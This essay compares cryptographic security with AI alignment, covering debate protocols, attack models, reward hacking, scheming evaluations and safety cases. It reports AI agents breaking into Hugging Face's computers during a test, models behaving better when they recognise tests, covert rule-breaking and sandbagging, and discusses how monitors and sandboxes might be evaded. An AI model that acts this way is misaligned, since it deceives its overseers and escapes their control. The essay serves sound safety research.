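An unstable argument doesn't help a dishonest Alice, because Bob can still defeat it. But an honest Alice who has only unstable arguments also loses. This is a serious restriction in mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check such proofs in Lean instead.

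The theorem also makes strong assumptions. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim in some stable argument for the truth. Training must reach a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice chooses the strategy that serves her best given that Bob will make his best reply to it. If both conditions hold for nearly all questions, Alice answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε, where ε is now a chosen error tolerance.

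The researchers prove that a good enough Bob exists by constructing him with a method that nobody can run, because it requires the true answers. They also prove a limit on how much more computing he needs than Alice, but it includes the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. For ten subclaims, the factor is about ten billion. A Bob who needs much less computing may exist, and ordinary training may find him, but the theorem guarantees neither.

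The main theorem in an earlier version of the work was wrong. The definition of stability used conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given the others) when it should have used the probability of each subclaim on its own. Three of the six researchers found the mistake and repaired the proof, and the July 2026 version includes the correction. As with OAEP, the definitions were exact enough for specialists to find and fix the error.

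### Proofs from a single system

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two systems with equal abilities and the right incentives, at least one of which tells the truth. They prefer to have one untrusted system prove its answer to a weak judge. Cryptographers have studied such proofs since the 1980s, but the standard results apply to computations whose every step the judge could in principle inspect, not to those that consult human judgement as an oracle.

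For some computations no method can work. Suppose a conclusion depends on whether the number of "yes" answers among 100,000 human judgements is odd. One false answer would reverse the conclusion, so the judge would have to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore consider robust computations, whose results stay the same if only a small share of the answers is wrong. If a false conclusion requires more than 1 per cent of the answers to be false, a judge who checks 500 at random will find a false one more than 99 per cent of the time. The actual protocol is more complicated, partly because the system might change its answers once it knows which ones the judge will check. To prevent this, the system must first send a checksum of all its answers.

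Robustness serves much the same purpose here as stability does in prover-estimator debate. Chen and colleagues think designers could often achieve robustness by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This would remove occasional mistakes but not a mistake that most people make.

### A security game for AI systems

In March 2026, Villa and colleagues proposed a more general attack model, a security game that covers any AI system that learns from data and answers prompts. They describe such a system with two algorithms. LEARN trains a model in one or more rounds, each with newly collected data. INFER takes the finished model, a user's prompt and some context, such as an email the user wants summarised, and produces a result.

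The attacker always chooses the prompt. The analyst decides which of four further abilities he has.

| Ability | What it allows the attacker to do |
|---|---|
| see_model | Inspect the model during or after training |
| inject_learn | Change the data in a round of training |
| black_box | Put questions to the finished model before choosing a prompt |
| inject_infer | Choose the context as well as the prompt |

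The attacker uses his abilities to prepare a prompt, INFER computes the result, and he wins if the result is unacceptable. A further rule excludes trivial wins, such as when an attacker who controls all the training data teaches the model that elephants can fly and then asks it whether they can.

Models also give unacceptable results when nobody is attacking them. Villa and colleagues therefore define

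advantage = P(attacker wins) − (1 − p),

where p is the probability of an acceptable result without an attack. If a model fails 2 per cent of the time on its own and 30 per cent of the time under attack, the attacker's advantage is 0.28. The system is secure if no attacker who works in polynomial time can get an advantage above a stated limit.

The game specifies the adversary and the budget, but it takes the goal as given. A function φ, called a predicate, takes the prompt, the context and the result, and returns 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless. Villa and colleagues state that no program can compute φ. Their example is a user who asks about her next meeting and is told that it is the one after her current meeting, which is correct but useless. They write that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for complex systems with many purposes.

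They add that people disagree about what is harmful, and that without regulation the developer makes the final decision. If a developer wanted a model to tell people that elephants can fly, a model that said so would be meeting its objectives.

In the indistinguishability game for ciphers, the referee tosses the coin, so he knows at once whether the attacker guessed correctly. Without φ, a referee cannot declare a winner. A tester can ask people or another model to judge the results, as researchers do with jailbreaks, but this measures only how often the attacker gets a result those judges reject.

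Some theorems hold for any φ. Villa and colleagues show that if one model proposes answers that meet one criterion, and a second model filters them by reliably recognising whether they meet another, the pair meets both criteria. But the designer still needs such a filter, and proving that it recognises harmful answers, for example, requires a definition of harm.

Shafi Goldwasser, who defined semantic security with Micali, met the same obstacle when she considered using cryptographic tools for alignment. In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), she says she does not know what aligning a model with human values means, because those values "seem to be a moving target". Secrecy was also a vague idea before cryptographers defined it, so her difficulty doesn't prove a definition is impossible. But she and Micali could define secrecy without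 considering what a message was about or who would read it, whereas whether a model's answer is acceptable usually depends on both.

Theorists of debate avoid the problem by modelling human judgement as an oracle whose answers count as correct. This gives their theorems an exact goal, but a debate then succeeds if it leads to the conclusion people would reach after careful checking, even if that conclusion is wrong. Wei Dai thinks disputed questions of value rarely allow a clean attack, and on those questions the oracle could only reflect how opinion is divided.

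### The trained system as the adversary

Villa and colleagues define security as protection against malicious actors "other than the model itself". They class harm that occurs without an attacker as a safety problem and attribute it to the model's "inabilities". A model that deceived people to pursue its own aims would fit neither description, although much alignment research is about such models.

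A cryptographic definition of security covers every attacker within stated resource limits, whatever the attacker's aims. Alignment researchers can treat a trained model as such an attacker, and the theorems about debate cover every strategy open to a dishonest debater. In cryptography, however, the honest parties run a program that the designer wrote, whereas the honest debater is a trained system whose aims and abilities its developers cannot directly choose. If training produces an honest debater that is too weak to answer its opponent, or that does not try to win, the judge loses the protection the theorem describes.

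An analyst also can't easily assume a limit on the attacker's computing power, as a cipher designer does when choosing a key length, because nobody knows in advance what a model will be able to work out after training. In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the computing needs of Bob, the estimator, relative to those of Alice, the prover, so they don't have to know how capable she is. Someone using the protocol would still have to find out whether the model playing Bob was capable enough.

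Their guarantee is also an average over the questions used in training. If ε is 0.1 per cent, Alice may answer up to 0.5 per cent of the questions wrongly, or 5,000 in a million. If these errors were scattered at random, most might do little harm, but a system with aims of its own could make them on the few questions where they would help it most. The theorem does not rule this out. Cryptographers exclude the equivalent problem by letting the attacker choose the messages in the indistinguishability game. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the limitation, though they believe a guarantee of this kind has to be an average. They also list the risk that debaters hide information in their subclaims as an unsolved problem.

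### Exact definitions of narrow properties

Researchers do not have to define acceptable behaviour in general before they can prove anything. Cryptographers defined secrecy without defining a good communication system, and some properties of AI models allow equally exact definitions. The privacy of training data is one. Villa and colleagues describe an existing game for it:

1. The attacker chooses all the training data except one item, and proposes two candidates for that item.
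2. The referee tosses a coin to choose between the candidates, adds the chosen one to the data and trains the model.
3. The attacker examines the model and guesses which candidate the referee used.

The referee knows the answer, so nobody can dispute who has won. A model is private if no attacker does noticeably better than chance.

Villa and colleagues argue that a model which passes this test cannot be useful. Suppose a classifier trained on 1,000 correctly labelled pictures of cats and dogs calls a new picture of a cat "cat" 95 per cent of the time, and one trained on the same pictures with every label swapped does so 5 per cent of the time. If the labels are swapped one at a time, the figure falls by 90 points over 1,000 swaps, so at least one swap must lower it by 0.09 points or more. An attacker who proposes the picture changed in that swap, once with each label, as his two candidates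 can do slightly better than chance. Goldwasser and Micali used the same reasoning when they changed a message one bit at a time.

A classifier that revealed nothing about any single picture would therefore have learned nothing about cats and dogs. But the necessary leakage shrinks as the data grow. With a million pictures, the same calculation requires some swap to change the figure by only 0.00009 points. The definition therefore allows a useful classifier that reveals very little about any one picture, if the designer states how much leakage is acceptable instead of demanding none.

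## Which conditions of cryptography's progress alignment shares

AES needed more than exact definitions. Its design did not change, so analysts could attack it for years while people went on using older ciphers. Its designers had published the whole specification, and there were already two decades of work on DES to build on. Alignment researchers have some of these advantages and lack others. Some of them doubt that the comparison is worth making, because they think training a neural network has little in common with securing a system against attack.

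### Pope's objection and the replies

Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, argues that intuitions from computer security are a poor guide to machine learning. A small mistake can break a secure system. For example, a computer that stores hashed passwords adds a random string, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, so that a thief cannot look up the hashes in a precomputed table. If a programmer adds the salt after hashing, the thief can remove it and use the table. Neural networks are much more robust. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance. They can also retrain a model separately for two tasks, then add both sets of weight changes to the original to get a model that is better at both.

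Defenders of the security mindset reply that Pope is describing good programming practice. Schneier, who popularised the term, used it for the habit of asking how something could be made to fail. One of his examples was a company that posted live ants to buyers of its ant farms, and he noticed that it would post them to any address a customer gave. A network that still works after someone swaps its layers will do so even if it has learned the wrong goal, so this robustness doesn't make it safe.

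Pope's argument about the adversary is harder to answer. A security measure that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt to it. A training method that gives a model good values 99 per cent of the time does not get worse with use, because nobody is trying to defeat it. Pope thinks developers could improve such a method further by training several models and having them check one another. If a developer trains three models and follows the majority, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of bad values, the chance that at least two have them is about one in 3,400. But if all three would fail together because of a shared cause, such as a mistake in their training data, the chance is still one in a hundred.

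Pope accepts that users attack models with jailbreaks, but points out that ChatGPT was not trying to jailbreak itself. He also accepts that a catastrophic alignment failure would create an adversary, the misaligned model. But he thinks this possibility does not make current research a contest with an adversary, and that researchers should look for methods that avoid creating one.

Yudkowsky had partly answered this in 2017, when his character Coral said that the search for unusual states matters more than the attacker. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training strengthens those that score well, is a search of this kind. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may find and exploit it, which developers call reward hacking. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no hostile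 user had directed them to. METR, an independent organisation that investigated, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

The incident does not show that the agents had lasting hostile aims, and Pope could say that it supports his remedy. He had written that the way to prevent bad habits is to avoid rewarding them, but admitted that this is difficult when developers don't know exactly what their scoring rewards. OpenAI now calls avoiding rewards for bad habits its first line of defence, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

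Pope also remarks that a security mindset would be a terrible way to bring up children. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of his essay disagreed, at least for parents who want intelligent children who think for themselves. Good teachers choose their examples carefully so that pupils infer the right rule and not another that also fits. The builder in the vault game had the same problem, since two reporters fitted all the training scenes.

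### Breaks that settle little

Yudkowsky said that people become experts in cryptography by breaking things, and hoped some of those experts would start breaking AI systems. Pope objects that this works in security because people can tell whether they have broken something and roughly what the break means. In 2001 the researcher Bill Hibbard suggested training machines to recognise human happiness and rewarding more powerful machines for producing it. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine might fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's plan would work, but says Yudkowsky's objection doesn't break it, because the objection depends on untested beliefs about what goals a system learns from rewards.

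His other example did lead to an experiment. The alignment researcher John Wentworth had suggested that training might produce "optimization demons", patterns that reinforce themselves by exploiting flaws in the search. The pseudonymous DaemonicSigil then built a case where this happened, though it was unlike ordinary training and had only 16 adjustable numbers. About two and a half years later, Ulisse Mini raised the count to 1,000 and got very different results, which weakly suggested that demons become less common as networks grow. Researchers still disagreed about what this meant for real networks, which have billions of weights.

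Cryptanalysts also start with small versions of a cipher, but they can often calculate how much harder an attack will be on the full version, as Biham and Shamir did for DES. Nobody had a comparable rule for optimisation demons, so a result for 1,000 numbers was weak evidence about what would happen with a billion.

### A more capable adversary

Other researchers think alignment will be harder than cryptography if models learn to scheme, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. A cipher designer has a large advantage because they can counter a stronger attacker with a longer key, which requires little extra computation. Nobody has found a similar advantage for people who oversee a model. The designer can also recruit attackers who gain by reporting what they find. A scheming model would gain by concealing its abilities during a test, so it might hide a weakness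 that it could expose better than any other attacker.

Pope does not believe ordinary training is likely to produce such a model, and says the arguments for expecting one depend on unproven claims about how training works. A cipher designer doesn't have to settle this kind of dispute, because assuming a determined adversary only means adding a few more rounds to the cipher. An AI developer who assumes one may have to reject training methods that would have worked well, which was Turner's complaint about the builder-breaker game. But if the developer wrongly assumes there is no adversary, tests of the finished model may be misleading.

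### Testing a model that changes

AES has the same ten, twelve or fourteen rounds as when NIST adopted it, so a 2013 attack on seven rounds was still a useful starting point for Anthropic's model in 2026. The contests let designers make small changes between stages of review, but analysts then had a fixed specification to attack.

Language models do not stay in use long enough for this. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, assesses each new one afresh. Its *Scheming research* lists assessments of Meta's Muse Spark, dated 26 May 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 9 July. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after the second assessment. Apollo also judged GPT-5.6 Sol relative to other models, and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in those models. If testers compare each model only with its recent predecessors, the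 risk can rise gradually even if every model passes.

Researchers could instead treat the training method as the scheme under review. Developers often apply the same method to many models, so a flaw in it may affect all of them, just as differential cryptanalysis worked against many ciphers. The theorems about debate likewise apply to a protocol rather than to a particular model. Methods and protocols are the best hope of a stable target in alignment. But a method that works on one model may fail on a more capable one, and developers cannot yet calculate at what level of capability it will fail.

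A single model may also behave differently when people use it in a new way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that the company let some employees use. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks, and then restored limited access. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic similarly argued in November 2026 that common safety tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

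A cipher works the same way whether or not someone is testing it, but a model may notice a test and behave differently. In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published a study of training meant to reduce "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about written rules against these actions before acting. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that it misbehaved less when it believed this. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising tests.

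If a model can recognise tests, its measured rate of covert actions could be much too low. Suppose a model recognises four tests in five and takes no covert actions in those. If its overall rate is 0.4 per cent, its rate in the remaining tests is 2 per cent, which is the better guide to how it will behave in ordinary use.

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 recommend measuring how often models recognise that they are being tested, and stopping work if the rate passes a set threshold. They also recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score the model during training. Otherwise the model might learn to leave out thoughts that lower its score, and the measured rate could fall just because it had stopped writing down its suspicions.

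### What developers can fall back on

When Rainbow and SIKE were broken, the people who had proposed them lost years of work, but hardly anyone had used them to protect secrets, and internet users still had older schemes. Other cryptographic failures did more harm. The German forces could not take back the secrets they had sent with Enigma, and nobody can re-encrypt the copy of a message that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

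AI developers can fall back on an older model or pause training, and OpenAI did both in 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that after the Hugging Face attack, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards in smaller runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Customers could continue to use earlier models, much as internet users continued to use RSA.

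This fallback is weaker than the one in cryptography. An old cipher does the same job as its replacement, perhaps more slowly, but an older model cannot do everything a newer one can, so customers and competitors pressure a company that waits. NIST lost no sales during the nearly eight years it spent choosing and publishing the post-quantum standards.

A cipher under review also can't hurt anyone unless someone uses it, but an AI model can do harm while it is still being tested, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. The AI Security Institute, the British government body responsible for testing advanced models, writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A developer may therefore need protection before the model has passed any review.

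OpenAI's answer is to combine several layers, including alignment training, sandboxes that restrict what a model can reach, and monitoring. If three layers each failed independently once in a hundred attempts, all three would fail together once in a million. This estimate is most reliable when the layers have different weaknesses, as when someone combines encryption schemes based on different mathematics. But a model capable enough to escape a sandbox may also know how to avoid a monitor, just as an attacker who had found two of Amber's hidden keys could probably find the other five.

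### Openness and the missing key

Kerckhoffs' principle lets a cipher designer publish everything except the key. The key is small and random, and its owner can replace it within seconds. AI developers who want to follow the principle have to decide which part of their system could serve as the key.

| Possible secret | How easily the developer can replace it | What someone gains by obtaining it |
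|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Only by expensive retraining | The whole model, including any dangerous abilities |
| Unpublished test questions | Easily, if people can write good new ones | A way to train a model to pass |
| The details of a monitor | With some work | A better chance of avoiding it |

A model's weights resemble Marshal Suchet's codebook more than his key. A thief who copies them has the whole model, and the developer cannot change them without training another one. If the model has dangerous abilities, it fails Kerckhoffs' second requirement, that a system must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Test questions are more like a key, but they stop being useful once a model has seen them in training.

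The principle is stricter if the model may be the adversary. Language models learn from published text, which can include papers about how developers train and monitor them. A developer should therefore assume that a model has learned the general design of its tests, and keep only the particular questions secret from it. The developer may still have good reasons to hide the general design from rivals and thieves.

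Hall and colleagues describe security through openness as a way of deciding what to disclose and to whom, and they do not recommend publishing every detail. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw usually reports it privately and publishes it after the maker has had time to fix it. Keeping the attack secret indefinitely would leave the flaw in place for someone else to find. Other designers also learn what to avoid from published attacks, and Hall and colleagues say the best ones include a remedy.

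Private disclosure works well when the maker can repair the flaw quickly. A software company can often fix a flaw by correcting one faulty check, but an AI developer may have to retrain a model without knowing whether that will remove a bad tendency. Because the repair can take longer, publishing the flaw can help attackers for longer. Hall and colleagues add that outside researchers face unclear and inconsistent rules about testing AI systems, and that specialists disagree on whether these researchers need the weights, the training data or only the ability to put questions to a model.

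Much of the testing in late 2026 still took place inside the companies, according to Business Standard. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work within a company and have deep, lasting access to its models. This would resemble the NSA's role in DES, which outsiders could not check, more than the AES contest. Embedded evaluators could find serious faults, but the public would have to trust their reports unless they could publish enough evidence for others to repeat the tests. Publishing more would not be enough by itself. Schneier has said of open-source software that openness improves security only if people study the code and its developers promptly fix the flaws those people find.

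### Whether automation can save time

Rainbow and the idea behind SIKE each survived for more than a decade before analysts broke them. No method for aligning one generation of AI systems will get a decade of scrutiny before a new generation replaces those systems. Some researchers hope AI systems will compensate for the shorter time by doing the research themselves. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would try to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person. The company closed the team in less than a year, but others took up the idea. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, had argued that people can use such help because judging research is easier than producing it.

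The attack on HAWK supports Leike's argument as applied to one kind of research. Anyone could check the result by running the program, so it didn't matter whether the model was honest or understood what it had done. The attack on seven-round AES supports the argument less, since people took longer to check it than the model took to produce it.

Some safety research has results as easy to check as a recovered key. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the live internet from inside its training system, escape its security boundaries, or contact agents they are isolated from. If an attempt succeeds, a record of the connection can prove it. Automated attackers can therefore test a sandbox much as cryptanalysts test a cipher, and quickly enough to keep up with new models.

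People have much more to check when an automated researcher reports a good way to train honest models. They have to decide whether its tests measured honesty, whether the tested model recognised them as tests, and whether the method will work on the next model. If the researcher is scheming, it may choose tests that a flawed method passes. Its failure to find a fault may be even weaker evidence than Claude's early failure on AES, because a scheming model might fail on purpose, for example when asked to escape from a sandbox.

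Automation may speed up the development of models as well. If AI systems made both alignment research and model development ten times faster, researchers would have as many results for each new model as before, but people would have only a tenth of the time to check them. Cryptography has less of this problem, because a faster attack on AES does not make anyone replace it sooner with a less familiar cipher.

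### Safety cases and security proofs

In other industries where failures kill people, companies justify a system with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It hoped that these documents would eventually become full safety cases, which it called an "aspirational north star", but said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations. The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model.

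A safety case serves some of the purposes of a security proof. Its writer has to state what the system must not do and which assumptions support the conclusion, so critics can challenge each separately. Apollo lists four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently before continuing to develop frontier models. Apollo defines subversion as a model's attempts to undermine how its developers align and control it or its successors.

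| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | A training task in which subversion raised the score |
| Strong tests and deliberate attacks suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion | A test in which it attempts subversion |
| The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally | One record of an attempt |
| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | An example that the monitors miss |

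Critics could refute any of these claims with one good example that other people could examine, which would be something close to a witness. Supporting the claims is harder. The third depends on the fourth, because a company can say that no attempt took place only if it would have noticed one. The second depends on the model behaving in tests as it would elsewhere.

Even without these problems, testing provides only limited support. If a model completes 10,000 independent tests without misbehaving, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of misbehaviour in such tests is below about three in 10,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean tests. A cryptographic reduction avoids this limit because it relies on a hard problem instead of a sample of attacks. No one has found a problem that could serve the same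 purpose in an argument about a model's aims.

Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible, and that a safety case should ideally establish a limit on the probability of catastrophe. *Toward Safety Cases For AI Scheming*, a sketch from the same year, said that it lacked crucial details. The British AI Security Institute has said that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model. Researchers do not know how to state its main claim, which a cryptographer would have to settle before starting a proof. They also do not know how to put a number on their confidence in the supporting arguments, or how far a test result applies beyond the test.

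Cryptographers also rely on judgement when they choose a definition or assume that a problem is hard, but they have confined much of this judgement to a few problems that thousands of people can study for decades. A safety case requires judgement about one model and its safeguards, and the company that wants to continue training the model usually has most of the evidence. OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model could advance to the next stage. Its Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. NIST could refuse to adopt a cipher, while the AI Security Institute says that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

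OpenAI's safety case during training relies heavily on containment, because the company says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It can define an escape from a sandbox almost as exactly as a cryptographer defines a recovered key. OpenAI expects alignment to matter more once people use the model for practical work and give it access to files, tools and the internet. The company then needs evidence about what the model will do with this access, but it has no equally exact test for that.
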